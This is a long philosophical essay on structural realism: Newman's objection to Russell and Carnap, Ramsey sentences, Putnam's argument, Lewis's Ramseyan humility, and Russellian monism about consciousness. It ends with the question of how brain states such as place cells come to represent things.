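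I find this hard to accept as a reading of the letter, and harder to accept as a defence. Russell corrected the typescript by hand, yet it shows no sign of a missing word. The remark also makes sense as it stands, because it would be remarkable to discover that the world contains some particular finite number of events. Nor does assuming infinitely many events answer Newman's objection. Some relation orders the whole numbers with a last member, and another orders them without one. The same holds for any collection of events of that size, so knowing that one of these orderings exists gives us no information about the events beyond their number.

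The letter's remarks on co-punctuality offer a better defence. If we know a particular relation from experience, and know that it also holds among unperceived events, we can say what structure that relation gives them. Like the claim about siblings, such a claim can be false. Russell may have treated the matter so calmly because his book already relied on relations that people perceive.

But on this defence, we would know something about the unperceived world beyond its structure, namely that its events stand in a relation whose quality we know. We would also need a reason to think that they stand in this relation. I may perceive that two of my percepts overlap, but I can't perceive that a percept overlaps an event I don't perceive. Demopoulos and Friedman complain that Russell's earlier theory did not allow us to be directly acquainted with relations between percepts and unperceived events,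 and that after Newman's paper he simply allowed it.

Landini thinks Russell needed to add less than this, only the assumption that unperceived causes correlate with percepts so that no cause produces two different percepts. This assumption is substantial only if "cause" keeps its ordinary meaning. If it means just "some relation or other", and there are at least as many unperceived events as percepts, we can always find a suitable relation by assigning each percept its own event. *A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception* (2013) presents the difficulty as a challenge to every causal theory of perception. If that is right, dropping Russell's structuralism while keeping his account of perception doesn't avoid the difficulty.

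### Carnap's founded relations

Carnap met the same problem when he tried to eliminate Rs in sections 153 to 155 of the *Aufbau*. He planned to start with a general empirical fact about Rs, for instance that exactly one of the senses constructed from it has five dimensions. He would then replace "Rs" in the statement of that fact with a variable, R, and define Rs as the only relation for which the statement is true.

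But Rs is never the only relation with its structure. The earlier example with five experiences shows why. Swapping experiences 2 and 3 in the list of pairs gives a new relation with the same structure, but this relation holds from 3 to 4, two experiences that the person never found alike. The pattern has no symmetries apart from leaving everything in place, so 120 different relations on the five experiences have it, and only one of them is Rs.

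Carnap answered that the other relations are arbitrary lists of pairs, whereas Rs is a natural relation that people can experience. He called such relations *founded* and redefined Rs as the only founded relation for which the statement is true. This definition works if no other founded relation satisfies the statement.

It is purely structural, however, only if "founded" is a word of logic. Carnap suggested that it might be, because the concept doesn't belong to any particular subject the way "mass" belongs to physics. He reasoned that anyone who builds a system of concepts, for any subject, has to start from founded relations. He was tentative about this and told readers they could skip these sections.

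The proposal fails a test for logical notions that the logician Alfred Tarski later gave. Roughly, a notion is logical if it still applies after any reshuffling of the things involved. "Transitive" passes, since a transitive relation stays transitive however its members are reshuffled. "Founded" does not pass, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. If it did, it would be useless to Carnap, because he needed a word that applied to Rs but not to the 119 reshuffled relations, and a notion that passes the test must apply to all of them or to none.

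Carnap was in a good position to see this. According to the encyclopedia's account of his later theory of science, he had proved in an unpublished note of 1927 that the ordinary notions of his logic are unchanged by every such reshuffling.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Fraser MacBride (2021) has reconstructed a position from within the *Aufbau* on which Carnap's treatment of "founded" may be plausible. Carnap's remark about generality at least gives him some reason to call the concept "logical", if "logical" means "needed for every subject". But he needed a different sense of the word. A completely general concept can still depend on what a relation is like, and a science that relies on such a concept does not deal with pattern alone.

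Demopoulos and Friedman ask why Carnap wanted to single out Rs. Like Russell, he could have said that there is a relation with such and such a structure. That statement contains only logical words, but it is the kind that Newman showed to be trivial. Demopoulos and Friedman allow that this was less obvious in the 1920s, because the proof for infinite collections needs strong assumptions about which sets exist, and logicians had not agreed whether these belonged to logic. In the *Tractatus* (1921), Ludwig Wittgenstein excluded from logic both set theory and any claim about how many things there are. On his view, "some relation has this structure" might be an empirical statement. This changes the statement's classification more than its content, because anyone who grants the number of things and that every list of pairs is a relation can still prove it without looking at the world.

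The failure does not affect most of Carnap's system. As long as he keeps the name "Rs", his structural descriptions can still fit many people whose experiences differ in quality.

### What happens if we keep the observations?

Newman's argument is strongest against descriptions that name none of their relations. Russell never went that far, because he thought we know the qualities of what we perceive. Philosophers now state positions like his using the Ramsey sentence, which Frank Ramsey introduced in 1929. To form one, we keep a theory's observational terms, replace its theoretical terms with variables, and put "there are properties and relations such that" at the front.

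Suppose physicists see flashes on a screen and hear clicks, and propose that each flash has its own hidden particle, which produces both the flash and a click at the same moment. The terms "flash", "click" and "at the same moment" are observational, while "particle" and "produces" are theoretical. The Ramsey sentence is then "There are a property P and a relation Q such that each flash has its own hidden thing with P, which bears Q to that flash and to a click at the same moment."

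The Ramsey sentence would be false if even one flash occurred without a click, whatever P and Q were, so it has some content. But suppose there were a hundred flashes, each with its click, and at least a hundred unobservable things of any kind. We can assign a different one of these things to each flash, let P be the property of being one of the hundred, and let Q hold between each thing and its flash and click. The Ramsey sentence is then true, even if the hundred things are grains of dust in another galaxy that have nothing to do with the screen.

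Nothing here depends on the example. Ketland (2013), in *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism*, states the general result, which he had developed in a paper of 2004. If we treat observable and unobservable things as two separate domains, a theory's Ramsey sentence is true exactly when the theory has a model that is correct about everything observable and that contains the right number of unobservable things. (A model is a collection of objects with relations that make the theory true.)

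Ketland uses this result to show that a Ramsey sentence can have more content than a claim about how many things there are. If we keep the observational words, the sentence has all the observational consequences of the original theory, which may be very rich, and adds only a claim about number. Critics and defenders alike often mistakenly reduce the whole sentence to that claim, which is right only if we replace the observational words as well.

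This is still a problem for structural realism, the view that science gives us knowledge of the unobserved world's structure but of nothing else about it. Structural realists want to say more about that world than constructive empiricism does. Constructive empiricism is Bas van Fraassen's view that to accept a theory is to believe only that it is right about what we can observe. Ketland argues that the two positions are almost the same if structural realists express theirs with Ramsey sentences. Demopoulos and Friedman, who drew philosophers' attention back to Newman's paper in 1985, reached a similar conclusion about Russell. They argued that his realism about unperceived events amounts to a theory about percepts plus a claim about how many unperceived events there are.

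Carnap used Ramsey sentences in his work from the 1950s on, and this result did not trouble him. He divided a theory into two parts. The first is the Ramsey sentence, which gives the theory's factual content. The second is a conditional now called the Carnap sentence: if there are properties and relations of the kind the theory describes, then its theoretical terms refer to them. Carnap regarded this conditional as true by definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he avoids Newman's objection because he never claimed that a Ramsey sentence describes hidden structure beyond what we observe. But his position does not help a realist, because it implies that a theory that is right about all observations is true, apart from matters of definition, and that there is no further question whether the particles are really there.

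The encyclopedia uses an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler to show how much a Ramsey sentence can lose. In a medical version, one doctor proposes that everyone with a certain condition has a fever and a rash, and another proposes that everyone with it has a fever and no rash. If we replace the name of the condition with "there is a property such that", both statements become logically true, because we can choose a property that nobody has. Yet the doctors would expect different things of a patient with a fever.

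On Carnap's view nothing has been lost, because a theory this tiny is already empty if the term gets its whole meaning from it. The philosopher Panu Raatikainen objected that doctors could find out that the theory is wrong, but they could do so only if "the condition" already meant something to them. Carnap's reply therefore works only for terms that have no meaning apart from the theory, and the dispute returns to whether the terms of real sciences are like that.

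### Putnam's version

In the 1970s the American philosopher Hilary Putnam arrived at an argument similar to Newman's, apparently without knowing of it. He began with a consistent theory whose predictions about what we observe are all true. Because the theory is consistent, it has a model. Suppose the model has as many objects as the world does. We can then pair each object in the model with one in the world, and let each theoretical word refer to whatever corresponds to its extension in the model. Under this interpretation, the theory is true.

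Putnam's target was wider than Newman's. Many realists think that even an ideal theory, one that passes every possible test, might still be false. Putnam asked what could make it false, given that there is always an interpretation on which it is true. A realist has to say that this is the wrong interpretation, and then has to explain what makes another one right. (Putnam later made a related argument about whether physical systems carry out computations.)

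Newman's argument fixes the structure up to isomorphism, while Putnam's fixes only which sentences are true, and models that are not isomorphic can make the same sentences true. Landini doubts that Putnam's version applies to Russell, because it uses a theorem about first-order logic, in which we can say "there is a thing such that" but not "there is a relation such that". Russell's logic allowed both. This is a fair point about the theorem, but Newman's proof starts with a structure, so it doesn't need the theorem to supply one.

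G. H. Merrill replied to Putnam in 1980 that not every set of objects is the extension of a physical property, so an interpretation that assigns "electron" to a random set is wrong. Putnam thought that this only adds the words "physical property" to the theory, and that we can reinterpret them along with the rest. Merrill's point is stronger than Putnam allowed if the world itself, not our description of it, rules out the bad interpretation. But that requires some properties to be special regardless of how we describe them.

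### Natural properties and physical necessity

David Lewis accepted this requirement. He held that a small minority of properties and relations are natural, meaning that things which share them really resemble one another, however we classify them. A structural realist can borrow this idea and claim only that some *natural* relation has a certain structure.

This removes the triviality. Suppose that four of the 512 relations on three things are natural. "Some natural relation forms a chain" is then true only if at least one of those four is among the six chains, and we can't find that out by counting. The claim becomes less informative as the number of natural relations grows. If 507 were natural, at least one would have to be a chain, since only 506 relations are not chains. So the reply depends on natural relations being scarce.

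It also requires some reason to think that the relations in our theories are natural. We can't simply define natural relations as the ones that occur in laws of nature because, as Demopoulos and Friedman note about a similar proposal, the question was which relations those are. Naturalness therefore has to be basic, or rest on something else that is. Newman dismissed this idea as absurd, while Carnap hoped to treat it as part of logic.

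I don't think it is absurd to say that some properties and relations are natural and others arbitrary. Physicists treat charge differently from membership in a random list, and it would be surprising if the difference existed only in their minds. But anyone who says this has given up the claim that we know only structure, because knowing that a relation is natural means knowing more about it than its pattern. What remains is the structuralism Chalmers defends, which includes natural properties and laws from the start.

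Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi preferred to leave the range of properties unrestricted and add operators such as "it is physically necessary that". At first sight this excludes the grains of dust, because no law connects them to the flashes, even if the two happen to match one to one.

But we can choose properties artificially across possible situations as well as within the actual one. Suppose that in every physically possible situation with flashes, each flash has a click and there are enough hidden things for each flash to have its own. We can then assign hidden things to flashes separately in each situation. Let P be the property of being one of the things assigned in whichever situation is actual, and let Q be the relation that each assigned thing bears there to its flash and that flash's click. Then it is physically necessary that every flash has its own hidden thing with P, and that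 this thing bears Q to the flash and its click.

With the operator, the Ramsey sentence implies that clicks *must* accompany flashes, which goes beyond any list of actual observations. But this is still a fact about flashes and clicks. To learn anything about the hidden things besides how many there are in each situation, we have to exclude artificial choices of P and Q, which means appealing to natural properties again.

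### Does the objection misread the claim?

Other philosophers think that structural realists never made the trivial claim. Votsis grants that it is uninformative to say only that some relation has a certain structure. But he argues that scientists study relations among things they can observe, extract the structure, and infer that the hidden causes have the same structure. This discovery has value even though a mathematician could have written down the same structure without observing anything.

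He compares this with counting. Anyone can work out that 133 and 123 make 256. But if I count two piles of 133 and 123 objects and get 256 in all, I have learned something about the piles, and I could have been wrong.

The comparison is fair for relations we observe but less convincing for hidden ones. When I count the piles, I know which piles I am counting, but when Votsis infers that relations among the hidden causes have the same structure, we have to ask which relations he means. If any relations will do, some are certain to have that structure. If he means the ones that produce the observed pattern, then "produce" has kept its meaning, and he knows more about one relation than its structure.

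Votsis accepts part of this. He thinks nobody can single out a physical relation uniquely, and he appeals to Quine, who argued that we can say what a theory's words refer to only by translating them into another theory, where the same question arises. Observation and structure narrow down the possible interpretations, and he thinks realists must live with the ones that remain. This view is consistent but has a serious drawback, since it means that a physicist who says electrons repel one another cannot claim to have one relation in mind rather than another that fits the same pattern.

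Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two things Russell might have meant. The first is that we know only that some relations make our theory true when every non-logical word in it is replaced, which amounts to a claim about number. The second is that we know the structure of the relations between things without knowing which thing is which. This second claim is far from trivial, and Lutz regards Newman's objection, read in this way, as simply an expression of structural realism.

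Suppose I know that "is the next older sibling of" puts the three siblings in a chain, but not what their order is. That narrows 512 possibilities to six, and a structural realist accepts not knowing which of the six is right. I can narrow them only because I have a particular relation in mind, and I have it in mind because I understand the words "older sibling". A structural realist needs some other way to have in mind a relation among things nobody has perceived, and a description of its structure can't provide one.

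Smithson (2017), in *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument*, reports a common complaint that replies to Newman give up the spirit of structural realism. He proposes returning to one of the usual arguments for the view, that it would be a miracle if our best theories predicted so much so accurately without being at least partly right about the unobservable world.

That argument already calls for more than a Ramsey sentence. If flashes and clicks always occur together, a common cause would partly explain why, but the existence of enough grains of dust to assign one to each flash would not. So a realist who believes in hidden structure because it explains what we observe has no reason to believe in bare structure. She believes in things that stand in causal relations, and she has to take "cause" as a word she understands.

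## Do physical things have natures that science leaves out?

A realist who takes herself to understand the words "cause" and "law" can claim to know how unobservable things behave. An electron, for example, repels other electrons, resists being pushed and curves as it moves through a magnetic field, and physicists can measure these effects to many decimal places. Besides behaving in these ways, the electron may have an intrinsic nature that explains why it does so and that physicists don't describe.

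In this debate, "structure" usually includes causes, laws and positions in space and time, so Newman's objection has less force here.

### Three claims that people run together

Philosophers who believe in such natures often hold that scientists describe only structure, that physical things also have natures that are not structural, and that nobody can know what those natures are. These are separate claims, and getting from each one to the next requires an extra premise.

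Anyone who infers hidden natures from the limits of science must assume that structure can't exist by itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Humility Regarding Intrinsic Properties* gives three common arguments for this assumption. The first is that relations need things to relate, and these things must be something in their own right. The second is that geometry and equations are too abstract to make up a world. The philosopher David Armstrong looked through the properties physicists list for one that would distinguish a solid object from an empty region of the same shape, and found none. The third starts from the fact that a stone has mass even when nothing pushes or attracts it. If its mass consisted only in how it would respond to being pushed or attracted, a fact about the actual stone would depend on situations that never arise.

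None of these arguments is conclusive. Some philosophers accept that relations can exist without independent things, and others think a power can be a real feature of a stone even when the power is inactive.

Concluding that these natures are unknowable requires another premise, about how people acquire knowledge. Russell thought some of them were knowable, because he counted our own percepts, whose quality we know, as physical events. Armstrong reluctantly accepted that the natures are unknown at present, but did not claim that they must remain so.

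We can also reject the claim that scientists describe only structure. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart pointed out that length isn't a relation just because we test it by comparing objects. Similarly, a scale reveals a stone's mass through its effects, yet mass may be a property the stone has in itself. Smart is right that there can be more to a property than how we measure it, but he can describe mass apart from its effects only with the word "mass" and a number.

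In 1787, Friedrich Heinrich Jacobi objected to Kant that nobody can consistently say that hidden natures exist and explain how things behave while also claiming to know nothing about them. Lewis avoids this objection by being more precise about what we don't know.

### Lewis's swap

In "Ramseyan Humility", published in 2009 after his death, Lewis argued that we can know that some basic property makes things behave as massive things do, but can never know which property it is. He called this thesis Humility, meaning only that our knowledge is limited in this way.

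Suppose there are two basic properties, A and B. In our world A fills the mass role, which means that things with A resist being pushed and attract one another. B fills the charge role. Now imagine a world where the laws swap these roles, and where everything that has A in our world has B instead, and vice versa. Every scale and voltmeter gives the same reading in both worlds, because the objects' properties are swapped along with the laws. If only the laws were swapped, stones would behave like electric charges and people would notice.

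Lewis's argument has several steps:

1. Physicists have found the true final theory, T. It has special terms, such as "mass" and "charge", for the basic properties.
2. The rest of our language is rich enough to report every possible observation, but it picks out basic properties only by their roles.
3. T's Ramsey sentence, which does without these special terms, has exactly the same consequences in the rest of our language.
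4. Evidence for T consists of successful predictions, so whatever supports T supports the Ramsey sentence equally.
5. More than one set of properties could fill the roles, and the Ramsey sentence would be true whichever set did.
6. So no observation can show us which set actually fills them.

Step 5 assumes that a property could have obeyed different laws and still been the same property. Philosophers use the term *quiddity* for whatever makes a property the one it is, apart from what it does. Quidditism is the view that two possible worlds can be alike except in which quiddity fills which role.

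Lewis also has an argument in which other properties replace the ones that fill the roles. The replacements might be "idlers", which exist in our world but appear in no law, or "aliens", which don't exist in our world. *Humility and Constraints on O-Language* explains that if the swap works, we can't know which of the actual properties plays which role, whereas if replacement works, we can't even know which of the possible properties are present. Frank Jackson added a case in which one property fills the mass role until noon and another fills it afterwards.

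Lewis did not find any of this alarming. He asked who had ever promised him that he could know everything.

### Gaps in the argument

In *Lewis's argument for Humility*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to nearly every step from 3 onward. Lewis proves only that T and its Ramsey sentence have the same *logical* consequences, and Schwarz shows why this isn't enough. In a language without the word "hand", "I have a hand" and "I have something" logically imply the same sentences, but only the first leads us to expect a limb. Schwarz adds that evidence can support a theory without following from it, for instance by being much more probable if the theory is true.

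He also finds a tension with Lewis's account of theoretical terms. If "mass" simply means "whatever fills the mass role", then T and its Ramsey sentence amount to the same claim, so our inability to find evidence favouring one over the other would not be a sign of ignorance. The fact we supposedly don't know must be a further one, that A rather than B fills the role, and T doesn't state it.

Schwarz describes a simpler argument that avoids most of these problems. To rule out the swapped world, we would have to observe that tables have A and not B. But we know A only as the property that fills the mass role, and in the swapped world some property fills that role too. He notes that we might still be able to rule that world out if water must contain hydrogen, hydrogen must contain protons, and protons must have A. The swapped world would then have no water, so observing a glass of water would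 be enough. But we probably know water, too, only by the role it plays. People in the swapped world also drink something clear that they call "water", and they could reason the same way.

This simpler argument is better because it requires only that the swap is possible and that we never encounter basic properties except through what they do. It doesn't require a final theory or a special account of evidence.

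### Langton's version of Kant

Rae Langton had argued for a similar limit in *Kantian Humility* (1998). She interprets Kant's claim that we can't know things as they are in themselves to mean that we can't know their intrinsic properties. On her account, we know a thing only if it affects us or our instruments, and it does so through its causal powers. She argues that these powers do not follow even from a complete description of the thing's intrinsic properties. If so, when a thing affects us, we learn about its powers but not its intrinsic nature.

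James Van Cleve objected that this would prove too much. If causal laws could have been different, as Hume thought, then nothing in a thing guarantees that it affects us as it does. If the lack of such a guarantee prevents knowledge, we know nothing about anything. Langton and Christopher Robichaud later said that the argument works even if the guarantee exists, as long as intrinsic properties and powers are different properties. But this weakens the argument, because we can learn about one thing from a different thing, as we learn about fires by seeing smoke. Jackson therefore thought that an argument like Langton's needs Lewis's point that different intrinsic properties could have produced exactly the same effects.

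### Is this ordinary scepticism?

In *Quiddistic Knowledge*, Schaffer (2005) accepts that properties could swap roles but denies that this makes them unknowable. He points out that Lewis's reasoning also works if we replace "which property confers which power" with "which reality confers which appearance". We can't distinguish our world from one in which we are dreaming, so by the same reasoning we don't know that there are tables. Most philosophers think the argument about dreams must fail, and Schaffer argues that the argument about properties fails for the same reason, whatever that reason is. For instance, someone who thinks we perceive tables directly can say we perceive charge directly when we put a finger in a socket.

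He adds that declaring the swap impossible wouldn't help. Perhaps charges really follow quite different laws and all our evidence to the contrary is misleading. Some philosophers think that charge could not have followed other laws, but they must still explain how we know that our evidence isn't misleading in this way.

But the analogy fails for one of the best replies to the sceptic, which is that real tables explain our experience more simply than a dream that happens to be consistent for decades. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dustin Locke argued that this kind of reasoning needs some feature that makes one hypothesis better than another, and that the swapped world has no such feature. It has as many properties as ours and equally simple laws. Simplicity gives us a reason to reject Jackson's case, in which two properties take turns in a role that one could fill,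 but we can't use it to decide whether A or B fills the mass role.

Schwarz identifies another difference in *Quiddistic Knowledge, Quiddistic Belief*, a short piece on Schaffer and Langton. A sceptic challenges beliefs that people already have, such as the belief that certain brain cells respond to horizontal lines, but nobody has a belief about which intrinsic property fills the mass role. Calling the properties A and B obscures this by making it seem that we can think about each one apart from its role.

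Ann Whittle thinks Lewis sets the standard for identifying a property too high. We know who Napoleon was from what he did and when he lived, even though someone else might have done the same things. In the same way, we know which property mass is from what it does. In *A partial defense of Ramseyan humility*, Locke answers that Lewis's demanding standard is still one legitimate sense of "identify". Both can be right, but then Humility matters less than it first seemed to. Whittle also points out that Lewis's basic properties have no character apart from being the properties they are. If so, all we don't know is which featureless property fills which role, and it is hard to say what anyone would gain by finding out.

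### Properties that are nothing but powers

If quiddities make no difference to anything we could discover, we might do better to drop them. John Hawthorne describes a view he labels causal structuralism, on which a property's causal profile is all there is to being that property, and quiddities are a will-o'-the-wisp. Dispositional essentialists such as Sydney Shoemaker and Alexander Bird hold that basic properties are powers by nature. On their view, nothing could be charge unless it made things with like charges repel, so Lewis's swapped world is impossible.

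In a talk for the Power Structuralism in Ancient Ontologies series, Wilson argues that the best reason to reject quiddities is simplicity. The objection that we don't know them is weaker, because a believer in quiddities can accept this, as Lewis did. It is harder to justify believing in differences that no scientist ever needs.

Schaffer objects that a badly informed scientist could believe that like charges attract. Her belief is false but makes sense, so there should be a possible situation in which it would be true. Shoemaker would say that she is imagining a different property, which resembles charge. Schaffer thinks that someone who defines all properties by their roles cannot give this reply. Charge is partly defined by force, and force by mass, so in a world without charge every other basic property would be different too. It is then unclear how the imagined property would resemble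 charge.

A more serious problem is a regress. If charge is only the power to produce force, force is only the power to produce acceleration in things with mass, and mass is only a power to resist force, then each property is defined by others that are defined in the same way. Russell complained in *The Analysis of Matter* that all the things in the world will "merely be each other's washing" if we turn everything into laws about other things.

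One of Schaffer's examples shows the problem. Suppose the only laws are that F produces G and that H produces I. F seems to differ from H because it produces G and not I. But G differs from I only because F produces it and H doesn't, so the explanation is circular.

Bird answers that a whole pattern can distinguish its members even if each is defined by the others, provided the pattern has no symmetries. The lack of symmetry also distinguished the items of the chain and most of the stations on Carnap's railway map. His answer is good if the laws of nature have no symmetries of the relevant kind. Electromagnetism taken alone has one, since its laws stay the same if we exchange positive and negative charge everywhere. Certain nuclear decays break that symmetry, so Bird can appeal to the rest of physics, but his view about what properties are then depends on what physicists find.

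It also seems possible for a world to have more properties than roles. In a case Schaffer takes from Hawthorne, the properties F and G each produce H, and together they produce I. F and G have the same role, yet there must be two of them, because neither produces I by itself. A dispositional essentialist has to either accept that F and G are distinct even though their powers don't distinguish them, or deny that such a world is possible.

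### Relations without independent things

James Ladyman and Don Ross go further in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), where they defend ontic structural realism. Earlier structural realists made a claim about what we can know, whereas Ladyman and Ross say that the world fundamentally consists of structure. On their view, no individual things with intrinsic natures underlie that structure, so science has no such natures to leave out.

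Their best evidence comes from quantum physics. If we toss two coins, there are four possible results, because heads-tails is different from tails-heads. But if two photons can each be in one of two states, physicists count only three arrangements: both in the first state, both in the second, and one in each. Exchanging the photons does not produce a new arrangement, which suggests that there is no fact about which photon is which beyond the pattern they form.

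The evidence does not require this conclusion, because we can also treat the photons as individuals and add that nature allows only certain joint states. Steven French, another defender of the view, accepts that quantum theory is compatible with both treatments. He and Ladyman argue that a realist should therefore believe only in the structure common to both. But when two descriptions fit equally well, we can also adopt a form of humility and conclude that we don't know which is right.

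The obvious difficulty is how a relation can hold if there is nothing for it to relate. Ladyman and Ross can reply that there are things, but that their relations make them distinct. In the cycle of three items, an arrow runs from a to b and none runs from a to itself, so a and b can't be the same item, even though no description distinguishes them. This shows how we can tell that a and b are two items, but it may not explain *why* they are two, since an arrow from one item to another already requires two items.

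A second difficulty is that mathematicians also study structures, and nobody thinks that every structure they describe exists as a physical world. Ladyman and Ross refuse to say what makes the world's structure physical rather than mathematical, because they think any answer would be empty words. They do hold that this structure involves laws and what must or could happen, which makes it more than a logical pattern. But then they have to take some notion of physical necessity as basic, as Lewis did with natural properties.

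### From structure to consciousness

Chalmers uses the claim that physicists describe only structure to argue against physicalism, the view that the physical facts make all the other facts what they are. His structure-and-dynamics argument has three premises. ("Dynamics" means how structure changes over time.)

1. Every physical truth is a truth about structure and dynamics.
2. From such truths, we can deduce only further truths about structure and dynamics.
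3. No truth about consciousness is a truth of this kind.

It follows that we could not deduce anything about consciousness from a complete physical description of the world. To conclude that physicalism is false, Chalmers also needs the premise that if the physical facts fix the facts about consciousness, an ideal reasoner could deduce the facts about consciousness from them. Some physicalists reject that premise. Torin Alter, who has defended the argument in detail, believes that the gap between structure and experience also explains why other arguments against physicalism seem convincing.

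In *Russellian Monism or Nagelian Monism?*, Stoljar asks what "structural" means in the argument. The word must have the same meaning in all three premises, and he argues that no available meaning makes them all true.

Suppose a structural truth is a truth about relations. The first premise is then doubtful, because nothing prevents physicists from describing properties that aren't relations. The second is false, because the relations between points in space imply the shape of the region they form. The third is also false, because some truths about consciousness are about relations, such as the truth that one pain is more intense than another. Alter suggested that truths about consciousness are not *solely* about relations, since this one is also about pain. But "the Earth is heavier than the Moon" isn't solely about a relation either, since it is also about two large bodies.

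Derk Pereboom offers a better definition, on which a structural truth is one that does not concern absolutely intrinsic properties, those that don't rest on relations among a thing's parts. Deducing a shape from relations is no longer a counterexample, since a shape does rest on such relations. But the third premise now requires the feeling of touching velvet, for example, to be absolutely intrinsic. Stoljar thinks this is an open question, as it is for the shape of a brain.

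Pereboom gave two reasons to think that experiences are absolutely intrinsic. The first was that introspection reveals their whole nature and shows them to be simple, though he has since told Stoljar that this argument isn't his considered view. It seems unconvincing in any case, because someone stroking velvet can tell how it feels but can't tell just by paying attention whether that feeling depends on something else. The second was that we can conceive of all the truths about relations holding without the feeling. Stoljar replies that this is conceivable in the relevant sense only if the feeling is absolutely intrinsic, so the argument assumes what it should prove.

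Chalmers defines a truth as structural if it is equivalent to a Ramsey sentence that uses only words for space and time, laws, mathematics and logic. This definition avoids the question of what properties are like in themselves, but it raises the question of what the spatial words mean. Chalmers has argued elsewhere that they refer to whatever properties normally cause our spatial experiences. Stoljar points out that if "there are spatial things" means "there are things with the properties that normally cause spatial experiences", a supposedly structural truth may imply that there are conscious experiences.

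Roelofs (2018), in *The Compatibility of the Structure-and-Dynamics Argument and Phenomenal Functionalism about Space*, replies that the deduction works only if we compare two worlds. We use experiences in our world to fix what "space" means, and can then apply the word to a world without any experiences. To deduce that another world contains experiences, we need the extra premise that spatial properties have the same effects there as here. Roelofs argues by analogy that such a premise shouldn't count. Suppose we name a certain shape after the happy tortoises that most often have it in our world. If we are told that in another world the shape belongs to the same kind of thing that most often has it in ours, we can deduce that the other world contains happy tortoises. But this doesn't show that we can deduce happiness from shapes. So Roelofs restricts the structure-and-dynamics argument's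 premise to say that structural truths about one world alone never imply that there are experiences in it.

This restriction is reasonable, and it rescues the argument from Stoljar's objection to the third definition. The premise that then most needs support is that every physical truth is structural. Mărăşoiu (2020), in *The Structure and Dynamics Argument against Materialism Revisited*, rejects it because of everyday objects rather than the objects of pure physics. Stoljar focuses more on future physics. He defends a view inspired by Thomas Nagel, who thought that we will need entirely new concepts to understand how matter produces minds. On this view, consciousness seems missing from the physical world because present-day physics is incomplete. Defenders of the argument expect any future physics to describe only more powers and patterns, which is a plausible extrapolation but still a prediction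 about theories nobody has written.

### Experience as the hidden nature

If the argument works, one way to keep consciousness within the physical world is Russellian monism, the view that physical things have natures that physicists don't describe and that these natures underlie experience. Alter defends a version in *The Matter of Consciousness*, which the University of Alabama (2023) described as tracing the gap between structure and experience to a deep level of the physical world.

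The view is attractive because it would solve two problems at once. Physical structure seems to need something to fill it, and experience seems to need a place in the physical world. If experience, or something that gives rise to it, fills the structure, we don't have to add a separate mental realm or change any equation in physics.

But Lewis's quiddities can't do this, because a property with no character beyond being the property it is doesn't help explain why velvet feels as it does. A Russellian monist therefore needs natures with a rich character. Lewis saw that natures of this kind might be an exception to Humility. According to Majeed (2016), the exception requires assuming that all the basic properties in our world are qualities of experience, and that we know which quality an experience has simply by having it. Someone who makes both assumptions can say that we know at least some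 of the natures that science leaves out.

Russellian monists disagree about whether the basic natures are experiences. Panpsychists say that they are, and that even an electron has an extremely simple form of experience. They then have to explain how billions of tiny experiences combine into one person's experience, which philosophers call the combination problem. In 1890 the American psychologist William James imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a twelve-word sentence. However close together the men stand, none of them is aware of the whole sentence. Saying that the particles in a brain are connected in the right way doesn't help unless we can explain why those connections produce a single experience when James's crowd has none.

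Other Russellian monists say that the basic natures are not experiences but can give rise to them. This avoids attributing feelings to electrons, but it faces a broader version of the problem that motivated the view. Cutter, in *Against the Middle Ground, Why Russellian Monism is Unstable*, states the principle behind it: no collection of truths that are not about experience implies, by reasoning alone, any truth about experience. If that principle is correct, adding these unknown natures to physical structure still doesn't let us deduce any truth about experience. To reject it, these monists have to explain why a nature that isn't experiential could imply experience when structure can't, without being able to say what that nature is.

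## What makes an internal state stand for one thing and not another?

Even if physical things have hidden natures that give rise to experience, those natures would not explain what a brain state is about. When a rat plans a route to food, something in its brain presumably stands for the places along the way. We would still need to explain why it stands for those places rather than for something else or nothing.

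Computer files raise the same problem in a simpler form. Suppose a file contains the numbers 65, 67 and 69, stored as 24 zeros and ones. A text editor displays it as "ACE". A synthesizer that uses standard note numbering plays F, G and A. An image viewer shows three dark grey dots. Nothing in the file makes one of these readings correct, and people determine how it is read by choosing a program to open it with.

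Nobody chooses a program for a brain, and a theory of representational content cannot appeal to a reader inside it. If a small person in the rat's head read its neurons, we would have to explain why her thoughts are about places, and that would require another small person in her head. *Representations gone mental* (Morgan, 2013) discusses this regress.

### Neurons as propositions

McCulloch and Pitts (1943) gave an early answer in their theory of neural networks, *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*. They assumed that a neuron either fires or doesn't at each moment, and treated its firing as equivalent to the proposition that its usual stimulus has occurred.

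*Rudolf Carnap–The Grandfather of Artificial Neural Networks* (Kardum, 2020) describes how Walter Pitts met Carnap. In 1938 Pitts, a self-taught teenager in Chicago, read Carnap's *The Logical Syntax of Language*, walked into his office, pointed out some problems in the book and left without giving his name. Carnap eventually found him and persuaded the university to give him a menial job. The personal connection and the borrowed notation are good evidence of Carnap's influence. But the notation comes from a later book than the *Aufbau*, and people can use it without believing that science describes only structure.

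One of McCulloch and Pitts's examples shows a difficulty with their answer. If a cold object touches the skin very briefly, people feel heat. To explain this, McCulloch and Pitts designed a net with a neuron for the sensation of heat. It fires if the heat receptor fired one step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier and was then silent on the next step. If a neuron stands for whatever makes it fire, this one stands for "heat or brief cold", and it is correct to fire after brief cold. We then can't say, as we would like to, that the neuron stands for heat and that brief cold causes an illusion. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

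### Four answers for one place cell

In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky discovered neurons in the rat hippocampus, now called place cells, that fire mainly when the rat is in a particular part of its surroundings. Suppose a rat's water bottle hangs in one corner of its box, and a place cell, P, fires when the rat is in that corner. Philosophers have offered four main kinds of reason why P might stand for that corner.

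The simplest answer is that P stands for the corner because the rat's being there reliably causes P to fire. But other things also make place cells fire. The philosopher Marco Facchin (2024), in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, cites experiments in which they responded to odours, touch and the timing of events. If a smell sets off P, a purely causal theory makes it hard to count this as a mistake. P may also fire when the rat is elsewhere and planning to go to the corner, and then its being in the corner can't be the cause.

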